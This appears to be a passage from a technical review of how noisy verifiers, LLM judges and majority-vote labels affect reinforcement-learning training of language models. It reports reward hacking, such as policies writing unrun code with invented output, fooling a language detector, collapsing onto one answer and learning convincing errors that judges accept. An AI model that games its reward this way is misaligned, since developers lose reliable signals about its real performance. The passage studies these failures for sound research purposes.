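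A real run may never reach these optima. In the model of Rad and colleagues, how fast an answer's frequency changes depends on how common it already is as well as on its reward. The plausible errors in this example would therefore become rarer at first, as right answers displaced everything else, and would start to spread only later and slowly. The example also treats "plausibly wrong" as a single behavior that the policy can adopt on every prompt. If producing a convincing error requires a different method for each problem, the policy learns much less from being rewarded for one.

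### Planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effect of such errors by adding them to a perfect checker. They call an error *random* if its probability depends on nothing about the prompt or answer except whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on other features of either. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. With accurate labels, both models improved from about 20% to 90% on this task.

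Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning, as the reward identity predicts. Most systematic false negatives also delayed it, even extreme ones. For example, a checker that rejected every answer in English rejected nearly every correct answer at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned arithmetic. OLMo learned to repeat English words in its answer, which made the language detector misidentify the language.

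Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one experiment, the checker accepted any number within a certain distance of the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every answer, so almost all labels in a group were equal and learning stopped at a mediocre accuracy. In other experiments, the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with "Certainly!" and mostly went on to do correct arithmetic, but its accuracy leveled off early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code, did not run it, and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 0.6% in that case, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

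To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, such as a word, as the average advantage that answers containing it would receive from a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others in their group. They then trained separate policies with a variety of three-token phrases as triggers:

| | Common at the start | Rare at the start |
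|---|---|---|
| Positive conditional advantage | accuracy levels off early | the phrase can spread, and accuracy levels off early |
| Negative conditional advantage | accuracy collapses | the phrase dies out and does little harm |

The result in the bottom right cell is reassuring about the plausible errors in the worked example, which are rare and always wrong. But these runs lasted only 500 steps, and the checker gave a trigger phrase the same reward as a right answer, not a higher one.

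In one of their experiments, more accurate labels led to worse policies. They took the checker that accepted numbers close to the right answer and halved its range, so that it accepted errors on only one side. The new checker wrongly accepted only some of the answers that the original wrongly accepted, so it made strictly fewer mistakes. Yet the policies trained on it did worse, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently, whereas the original range had the right answer in the middle.

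### Errors a policy cannot turn into a habit

Systematic errors do not always lead to collapse. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), a wrong reference answer is *active* noise if the policy can produce it and *inactive* noise if it cannot. Inactive noise denies the policy its reward for correct answers, but it cannot reinforce the wrong answer because the policy never produces it.

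The most harmful answer keys of this kind should therefore be ones that contain the model's own mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tests this by replacing right answers in the key with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key replaced, most policies did about as well as with a clean key. Qwen still did well on math and science problems with up to 70% replaced, but Llama, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports less encouraging results. At 50% noise, none of five newer algorithms did better than GRPO, and on a hard competition benchmark the noisy runs showed signs of collapse after 400 steps. Gupta and Joshi put the average loss in that work at 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%. They also note that the correction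 based on false-negative rates failed in that work even with the true rates.

A loss of 9.8 points is surprisingly small for a key that is always wrong. In the planted-error experiments, the single word "python" was enough to ruin a policy. The difference is probably that "python" earned a reward on every problem, whereas a wrong key for one problem rewards a mistake on that problem only. Flawed unit tests can also do little harm. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, tests that accepted some incorrect programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2 points.

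LLM judges are more worrying because their blind spots often affect many prompts at once. Gupta and Joshi cite VerifyBench, a benchmark of judges, where training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If its errors were random, an 81% accurate judge would usually have a positive J and should have improved the policy slowly. So accuracy helps predict the outcome, but the threshold for safe use seems to be well above chance, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for other tasks or longer runs.

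### How much the error rate can grow

There is a limit to how badly labels can deteriorate if the policy stays close to where it started. Let e(y) be the probability that the judge mislabels answer y, and d the average of e(y) under the starting policy π₀. Suppose a new policy π makes no answer more than C times as likely as π₀ did. Then the average error under the new policy is

Σ π(y) e(y) ≤ Σ C π₀(y) e(y) = C × d.

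This is a *coverage* bound. It works because the starting policy gives each of the new policy's answers with at least 1/C of the probability that the new policy does. The bound holds for any pattern of errors, random or systematic, and no tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the judge. For example, if a judge is wrong about only 1% of the starting policy's answers, a policy that gives only those answers has C = 100 and an error rate of 100%.

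The expected reward can exceed the policy's true accuracy by at most the same amount, C × d. For instance, if the reward reaches 0.95 and C × d is 0.05, at least 90% of the answers are right. But the improved judge in the worked example has d = 3%, so C × d stays within 0.05 only for C up to about 1.7. An ideal training run, which moves all probability onto the right answers, requires C = 1/0.6 = 1.67, almost exactly that limit.

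Reinforcement learning sets no useful limit on C. At the KL-penalized optimum, rewards between 0 and 1 allow C to reach exp(1/β), or about 22,000 for β = 0.1. Capping the KL divergence doesn't help much either, because it limits the average change, not the largest. In the worked example, a policy that gives only plausibly wrong answers has a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 from the starting policy, less than the 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

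Best-of-n is safer because an answer can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its starting probability. So C is at most n, and the label error rate on the selected answers is at most n × d.

This bound also shows how improving labels by voting can backfire. Suppose the first judge grades each answer many times. The majority verdict is then correct for all right and all plainly wrong answers, and label accuracy rises from 89% to 99%. But if the developer ranks answers by their share of favorable votes, plausible errors rank first and right answers second. The table compares this ranking with a single verdict per answer, where the developer picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all answers if the judge accepts none.

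| n | Right answers selected, one verdict | Right answers selected, share of many votes | Plausible errors selected, share of many votes | Bound, n × 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 94% | 4% | 4% |
| 16 | 92% | 85% | 15% | 16% |
| 64 | 92% | 53% | 47% | 64% |

The extra votes help with four draws but do serious harm with 64, because the ranking reliably selects a plausible error if one is present.

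The developer could avoid this by using the majority verdict as the score. Right answers and plausible errors would then tie, and about 98% of the selected answers would be right for n = 16 or more. In reinforcement learning, taking the majority of nine verdicts would shrink the extra reward for plausible errors from 0.05 to about 0.0009. The reward would then do little to encourage these errors, though it would not discourage them.

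### Accurate rewards that produce slow learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfectly accurate judge can be of little use for training a policy. The paper considers judges that output scores, and defines accuracy as the share of pairs of answers that the judge ranks correctly. Accuracy therefore depends only on the order of the scores, while *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt, depends on how far apart they are. A judge that gives a bad answer 0.500 and a good one 0.501 ranks them correctly but provides almost no signal for updating the policy.

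Their first theorem puts a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The limit is proportional to the initial reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so it doubles if the variance is 8 times lower. It applies to the true reward as well as the judge's. The limit arises because the gradient and its higher derivatives shrink along with the variance, so the gradient cannot recover quickly during training.

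Two further theorems use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. The first shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate judge under which the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate judge under which it rises fast. It rises fast because the inaccurate judge gives a high score to one very good answer, even though it gets nearly all other comparisons wrong. The second shows that the best judge for one policy can be useless for another, since a judge may distinguish well between the answers one policy tends to give but barely distinguish between the other's. Razin and colleagues stress that accuracy is still desirable, because less accurate judges are usually easier to exploit in long runs. They also prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n, where only the ranking matters.

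To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy, the small language model Pythia-2.8B, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used a stronger reward model as the gold-standard judge and trained five proxy judges on its preferences. The proxies differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers rather than from UltraFeedback. The researchers also trained the policy directly on the gold-standard scores, and on a version of those scores that kept the ranking but reduced the differences. They first put all rewards on a common scale.

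| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold standard, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

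The compressed gold-standard scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, a proxy also did better than the uncompressed gold-standard scores. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both sets of answers, had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation does not establish a general rule.

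The proxies lost their advantage with enough training, as the true reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and could fall. Proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback's answers but not on the policy's own were poor at raising the true reward and tended to cause reward hacking. Choosing a judge by its score on a public benchmark is therefore risky.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models with four publicly available reward models. The best reward model depended on the policy. For every policy, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own score the most, but the reward model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

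How much of this applies to GRPO depends on the labels. The main experiments used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO does, so if a judge shrinks all score differences on a prompt by the same factor, the division largely restores them. With labels of 0 and 1, the problem is different because a group has either some variation or none. Extra computation spent grading a group whose labels are all identical is wasted. If the judge is perfect and the policy writes eight answers to each prompt, fewer than 1% of groups have identical labels on a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, compared with 43% on one it gets right 90% of the time and 92% on one it gets right 99% of the time.

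## Cases where better labels produced better policies

### One round of DPO

In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared two judges by training the same policy with DPO on labels from each. Their judge, RISE, is a 32-billion-parameter model that analyzes two answers in writing before it picks one. They first trained it to imitate the GPT-4o judgments that matched known preferences. They then trained it with DPO on its own right and wrong judgments of examples that GPT-4o had judged wrongly or inconsistently. On RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better answer, RISE scored 92.7% and GPT-4o 86.7%.

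The policy, an in-house model, generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared them in a knockout tournament. The two best and two worst answers became the DPO pairs. The table gives the policy's scores out of 10 on AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese-language questions.

| Labels | Overall | Language | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| GPT-4o | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
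| RISE | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

RISE's lead over GPT-4o is 0.11 in reasoning and 0.02 in language. Its overall lead is 0.20, and by that score its labels doubled the gain, but no average of 0.11 and 0.02 gives 0.20. The two smaller leads are the safer estimate, though the paper reports no confidence intervals for any of the three.

GPT-4o also graded the final answers. That should have favored the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels, which makes RISE's lead more convincing. However, RISE learned to judge partly from GPT-4o, so the two may make the same mistakes, and a policy that exploited those mistakes would still have scored well.

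A judge with serious blind spots could also pass this test, because one round of offline training gives the policy little chance to exploit them. The judge only grades answers that the starting policy wrote. If 1% of those answers have a flaw that the judge scores highly, a set of 16 contains 0.16 flawed answers on average, so flawed answers can make up at most 8% of the two that the judge ranks highest. In online training, the policy would write more flawed answers in the next round and the judge would reward them again. DPO can exaggerate whatever distinguishes the preferred answers, but here the judge never rewards flaws that first appear during training.

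RISE's advantage also comes from how Yu and colleagues trained it. They did not compare it with a version of RISE that uses less compute, so the result supports better labels in general, not inference-time labels in particular.

### A judge's confidence as the reward

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge in 100 steps of online GRPO training. The judge reads a problem and an answer, without a reference answer, and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct but no written reasoning. It is built on Qwen3.8-27B, with an output layer that Agnihotri and Kapoor's company trained to choose among options.

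Language models often favor an option because of its position, so the judge answers twice, with "correct" and "incorrect" in either order. Agnihotri and Kapoor average the two probabilities to get p, then compute the reward

r = σ(1.036 × logit(p) − 0.556),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and σ is the inverse of logit. They fitted the two constants to 1,024 labeled answers from other models and then froze them. The formula makes the judge more cautious. A probability of 80% becomes a reward of 0.71, and 50% becomes 0.36.

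The rewards are meant to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers with a reward of 0.8 should be right. While that holds, the policy's average reward equals its accuracy.

A graded reward also distinguishes doubtful answers from nearly certain ones, which an accept-or-reject verdict may not. Suppose the judge gives three answers probabilities of 95%, 60% and 20%. If it accepts everything above 50%, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67, so training reinforces the 60% answer as strongly as the 95% one. With the probabilities themselves as rewards, the advantages are +0.37, +0.02 and −0.38, so training hardly changes the 60% answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a version of GRPO that preserves the size of these differences because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

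A calibrated judge can still have blind spots, since the 10% of answers that are wrong at a score of 0.9 could all be convincing errors of a kind the policy learns to exploit. The judge needs to stay calibrated as the policy changes, and Agnihotri and Kapoor measured whether it did during training.

Qwen3-1.7B was trained on math problems with four different rewards. One came from a comparison judge that used the same base model, prompt, averaging and type of correction as the judge with the trained output layer, but took its probability from ordinary next-token prediction. The random reward was a coin flip. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, checked against reference answers.

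| Reward | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | Average answer length after 100 steps, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | 72.2% | 837 |
| Random | 71.2% | 72.8% | 863 |
| Comparison judge | 74.8% | 75.5% | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 73.9% | 76.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 74.4% | 76.9% | 1,049 |

The calibrated judge beat the random reward by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 6.1, so the policy clearly learned something from its labels. It also came within 0.1 points of the answer key, although the interval allows a difference of nearly 2 points either way. Its 1.3-point lead over the comparison judge is less certain, because the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 and the comparison judge was ahead at step 50.

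The calibrated judge did produce better labels. On the policy's own answers, the average gap between reward and accuracy across ten ranges of reward was 7.4 points, compared with 14.1 for the other judge. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below true accuracy throughout, with no sign of the growing gap that reward hacking would cause. Agnihotri and Kapoor think the better labels made little difference to the policy because in 57% of groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong. Ranking right answers above wrong ones more accurately could help only in the other 43%.

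They also trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the policy solved at most three times in eight attempts. On these problems the judge became overconfident, giving answers an average 28% probability of being right when only 17% were. The reward in this run also included partial credit for the share of an answer that came before the first error the judge found. Right answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% after training with the answer key. Using the answer key for right answers and the judge's partial credit for wrong ones gave 75.7%, but one run per reward is not enough to tell which reward is best.

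The judge's confidence was also less reliable on code, probably because it reads programs without running them. Only 74% of the programs it scored above 0.9 before correction were right.

Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that the policy learned to solve new problems, because the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 85.2% to 88.4%. The alternative explanation is *sharpening*, where training makes the policy more often give the answers it already favored. Four attempts are too few to distinguish the two, since a policy that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all four attempts 66% of the time.

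The judge in the main experiment was about 15 times larger than the policy, which is a favorable setting for a judge. The training run was also too short to be a strong test for weaknesses in the judge, since it used 3,200 prompts, less than one pass through the 5,584 training problems.

### The policy's own majority vote

A policy can also label its own answers. It answers a question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if not. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, drew 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them with GRPO. For each benchmark, they trained on the test questions without the reference answers. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain math problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

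| Policy | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority-vote labels for MATH-500 worked nearly as well as training it on the answer key. Training the model on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others.

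On any single question, the vote can only reinforce the policy's most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of that answer goes to 1 under this reward, whether or not the answer is right. If the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the label is right, and training can raise accuracy on the question from 30% to 100%. If the policy instead gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, the label is wrong, and training can lower accuracy to zero.

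As with a judge's repeated verdicts, more votes do not help on questions the policy usually gets wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze questions with two possible answers. If the policy gives the more common answer with probability at least 1/2 + γ, the chance that the majority of m votes fails to pick it is at most exp(−2mγ²). As m grows, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions the policy usually gets wrong. Their training method makes more cautious updates when a vote is close, but it cannot detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin.

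Zuo and colleagues found that training could raise a policy's accuracy above that of its starting majority vote. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above that of its original 16-answer vote. This could not have happened if training on each question had changed only the answers to that question, so something the policy learned on some questions must have helped on others.

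Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation for why wrong labels do so little harm. A wrong answer usually differs from a wrong label too, so it correctly earns zero. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Giving every answer zero would have been about 87% accurate, though, because the policy was right only about 13% of the time. With a wrong label, every right answer earns zero and every rewarded answer is wrong, so Youden's index J is negative, but only slightly when few answers match the label. J is 1 when the label is right, so one right label can outweigh several wrong ones.

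### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how prompts in a batch affect each other through the weights they all update. On the models they tested, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that prompt. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, but the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those prompts.

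Errors specific to one prompt push the weights in unrelated directions. Across B prompts, their sum grows roughly with √B, while a push that the prompts share grows with B. With 256 prompts of equal strength, the unrelated errors add up to about 16 times a single push, and the shared ones to 256 times. Large batches therefore average out unrelated errors but not shared ones. To demonstrate this, Wilson and colleagues flipped answer-key labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a rule that targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The table gives the estimated cosine between the average update from the flipped labels and the one from correct labels. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error.

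| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority-vote labels scored 1.00, and an ordinary reward model scored 0.98. This again shows the difference between random and systematic errors, here in a single update. It suggests why majority votes may be safer at first than a judge of similar accuracy that makes the same errors on many prompts.

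Majority-vote rewards matched the answer key's direction at each step but did not lead to the same policy. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward and compared the policies on MATH-500 at step 20. Majority votes raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, close to the answer key's 26.2, but raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote by only 2.6 points, compared with the answer key's 9.9. Most of the gain looks like sharpening, in which the model gives its existing majority answer more often. Some of it was not sharpening, since 13 of the 66 hardest-level problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start had a correct one by step 20, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

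### Collapse in longer runs

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for longer and tested it on problems outside the training set. With two of the three training sets, its accuracy matched the best achieved by training on the answer key. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it kept pace at first with a model trained on the answer key and peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, reaching 75% of that model's final performance. Its accuracy then collapsed while its reward jumped, and the policy wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

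Always giving the same answer maximizes this reward, since the policy then always agrees with itself. It also makes all prompts share the same error, so averaging over a batch no longer helps. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a policy reasons correctly through a problem but gives 0 as its final answer because 0 has become the consensus. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports failures in long majority-vote training for every model tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

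Small training sets can prevent the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the policy soon settled on one answer per problem. All the answers in a group then received the same label, so learning stopped before the policy found a single answer to give to every problem. This may explain why Zuo and colleagues, who also trained on small benchmarks, saw stable results.

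Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO. Stopping training at the right moment worked, and they could identify that moment with correct answers to just 1% of the problems. Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented reward hacking over three passes, even when they judged difficulty by the size of the majority. They also had the starting policy label every problem once and kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable, with similar accuracy, because the policy could no longer change the labels by changing its answers.

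Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as the current policy's votes but reproduced much less of the update that the answer key would give. This finding and Shafayat and colleagues' could both be right, since Wilson and colleagues measured individual updates and Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over a long run. Fixed labels may improve the policy less per step but still lead to higher accuracy over a long run because they don't reward collapse.

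### Gains that do not come from the labels

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, so accuracy can rise without informative labels. Wilson and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that Qwen models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness, and they mention later work that traces some of the gains to test problems the model had already seen. A random label pushes the policy toward right and wrong answers equally on average, so the rest of any reliable gain must come from something else, such as a change in how the policy writes its answers.

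TTRL's results suggest that answer style affects accuracy. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500, but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. The policy could probably already solve many of these problems before training but often failed to finish its answers. A reward for finishing might have produced part of the gain.

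The size of the random-reward effect also depends on the model and setup. It was 0.65 points for Agnihotri and Kapoor, which is within the noise, so a developer cannot borrow this control from another paper. Each claim about labels needs its own comparison, with all other training settings unchanged:

| Claim | Run to compare with |
|---|---|
| The labels caused the gain | random labels |
| The policy learned more than how to finish and format answers | a reward for any complete answer in the right format |
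| Better labels train a better policy | labels from the worse judge |
| The judge's extra computation caused the gain | the same judge with less computation |
| The labels can replace an answer key | labels from the answer key |

A coin flip is an imperfect random control. Eight coin flips rarely all come up the same, while a good judge gives nearly equal scores to all the answers in many groups, so the random run makes more updates as well as worse ones. Shuffling the judge's labels within each group would remove their information while keeping the number of accepted answers the same.

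The final measurement should use an answer key and problems published after the model's training data, and it has to be precise enough to detect the expected difference. To distinguish a lead of 1.3 points from zero, Agnihotri and Kapoor would need about twice as many test problems and, they estimate, three training runs per reward.

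## Training against a fixed judge

A frozen judge's weights don't change during training, so its chance of accepting any particular answer stays the same. Its false-positive rate can still rise, because that rate is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently produces.

Take a problem that the policy never solves. At first, 75% of its answers are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts half of these. The other 25% are plausibly wrong, and the judge accepts 90% of them. The average reward is 0.60. Plausible errors earn more than that and plain errors earn less, so GRPO makes the plausible ones more common. Suppose each round of training doubles their odds:

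| Round | Share of plausible errors | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 66% |
| 2 | 57% | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% |
| 4 | 84% | 84% |

Accuracy stays at zero because there is no right answer for training to reinforce. On problems like this, the labels can only train the policy toward the errors that the judge rates higher.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from training a small policy against a fixed judge. In one word problem, Willowdale has 2,000 people, Roseville has 500 fewer than three times as many as Willowdale, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice as many as Roseville, so Sun City has 12,000. Before training, the policy answered 7,000 in one sample, which the judge scored 0.15 and rejected, and 14,500 in another, which the judge scored 0.32 and accepted. After 22 training steps, the policy claimed that 3 × 2,000 −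 500 = 550 and answered 1,550. The judge scored this answer 0.68, although it was further from the correct answer than either earlier one.

### Self-play on grade-school math

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect in self-play, where one model is both policy and judge. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math, and graded them without a reference answer. Each DPO pair combined an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected.

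Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted on the 1,319 test problems rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

Qwen3-4B gets about 93% of these problems right when it can reason freely. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the policy's reasoning and requiring a fixed answer format. The 20% accuracy therefore comes from a handicapped policy, which stands in for one working at the limit of its ability.

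Since the policy and judge were the same model, the judge might have become more lenient during training. To rule this out, Zhou froze the starting model and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. In the same test, the rate rose from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. The wrong answers the frozen 8-billion model accepted from after training were shorter on average than those it accepted from before, so a preference for length does not explain the increase.

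Zhou also repeated the training with labels from the answer key instead of the judge. The gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than 1 point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. In matching runs with the judge's labels, acceptance rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. So the judge's labels caused the inflation, although the 3-point gain suggests that the policy could learn little from such short training, even with perfect labels.

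With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, hacking appeared in three of five runs. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in those three and did not rise in the other two, while accuracy did not change significantly in any of the five. A single run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

The effect also occurs when reasoning is not suppressed. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B reason normally and write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, then used the same model as the judge for best-of-n. Sampling 16 programs instead of 1 raised the true pass rate only from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points.

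### A limit on the gap

The reward identity, acceptance = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR, limits how far acceptance can exceed accuracy, a. Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR) ≤ (1 − a) × FPR ≤ 1 − a.

The gap therefore cannot exceed the policy's error rate. Before training, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 20.9%, a false-positive rate of 65.1% and a true-positive rate of 96.4%, so the gap was already 51 points. Training added about 23 points, which brought the gap close to the limit. The next table compares this with other settings. The third row uses GSM-Plus, a variant of GSM8K, and the fourth uses TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

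| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap, in points | Gap after training, in points | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 91% |
| 8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93% |
| 4B, reasoning on, GSM-Plus | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not reported |

The gap in the third row is small because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. The judge was still unreliable and accepted 54% of them.

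The inequality is true by arithmetic, since acceptance cannot exceed 100%. The bound Zhou calls falsifiable can fail only when it is calculated from the accuracy before training, as in the table, because this assumes that training will not make the policy less accurate. Wang's runs violate that assumption. In one, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's acceptance reached 100%, so the gap was 98 points, above the predicted limit of 67.

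### Errors that other judges also accept

A policy might learn errors that its own judge accepts but a second judge would catch. Zhou tested this by having other models grade the 4B policy's answers from before and after self-play. The table shows the run with the smallest effects. J is Youden's index.

| Judge | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 |
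| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including one with 3.5 times as many parameters as the policy. J is so low that the verdicts barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Llama's false-positive rate rose least, and about half of its fall in J came from accepting fewer right answers. Zhou found that many errors passed three model families at once, so adding judges does not solve the problem either.

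Wang found weaker transfer when Llama-3.2-3B graded wrong answers that had passed Qwen2.5 judges. Errors learned against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge barely transferred. Those learned against the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges transferred in part, raising Llama's false-positive rate by 7% to 36% of the maximum possible increase. By the same measure, the rise in Zhou's study was 17% for the Llama judge and 65% for Gemma. The two studies therefore roughly agree about Llama, and how well a second judge catches errors seems to depend heavily on which judge it is.

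### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang trained two policies against eight frozen judges of different quality, in 12 pairings with two to four runs each. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without a reference answer, and answered yes or no without writing out its reasoning. Each policy then trained for 150 to 250 steps of GRPO, with the judge's calibrated confidence in "yes" as the reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

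For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start. The table lists the pairings by the judge's AUC on the starting policy's answers. Accuracy and acceptance are for 200 held-out problems, before training and at step 150. The last column compares the false-positive rate before training with the rate in steps 101–150.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Accuracy | Acceptance | False-positive rate |
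|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
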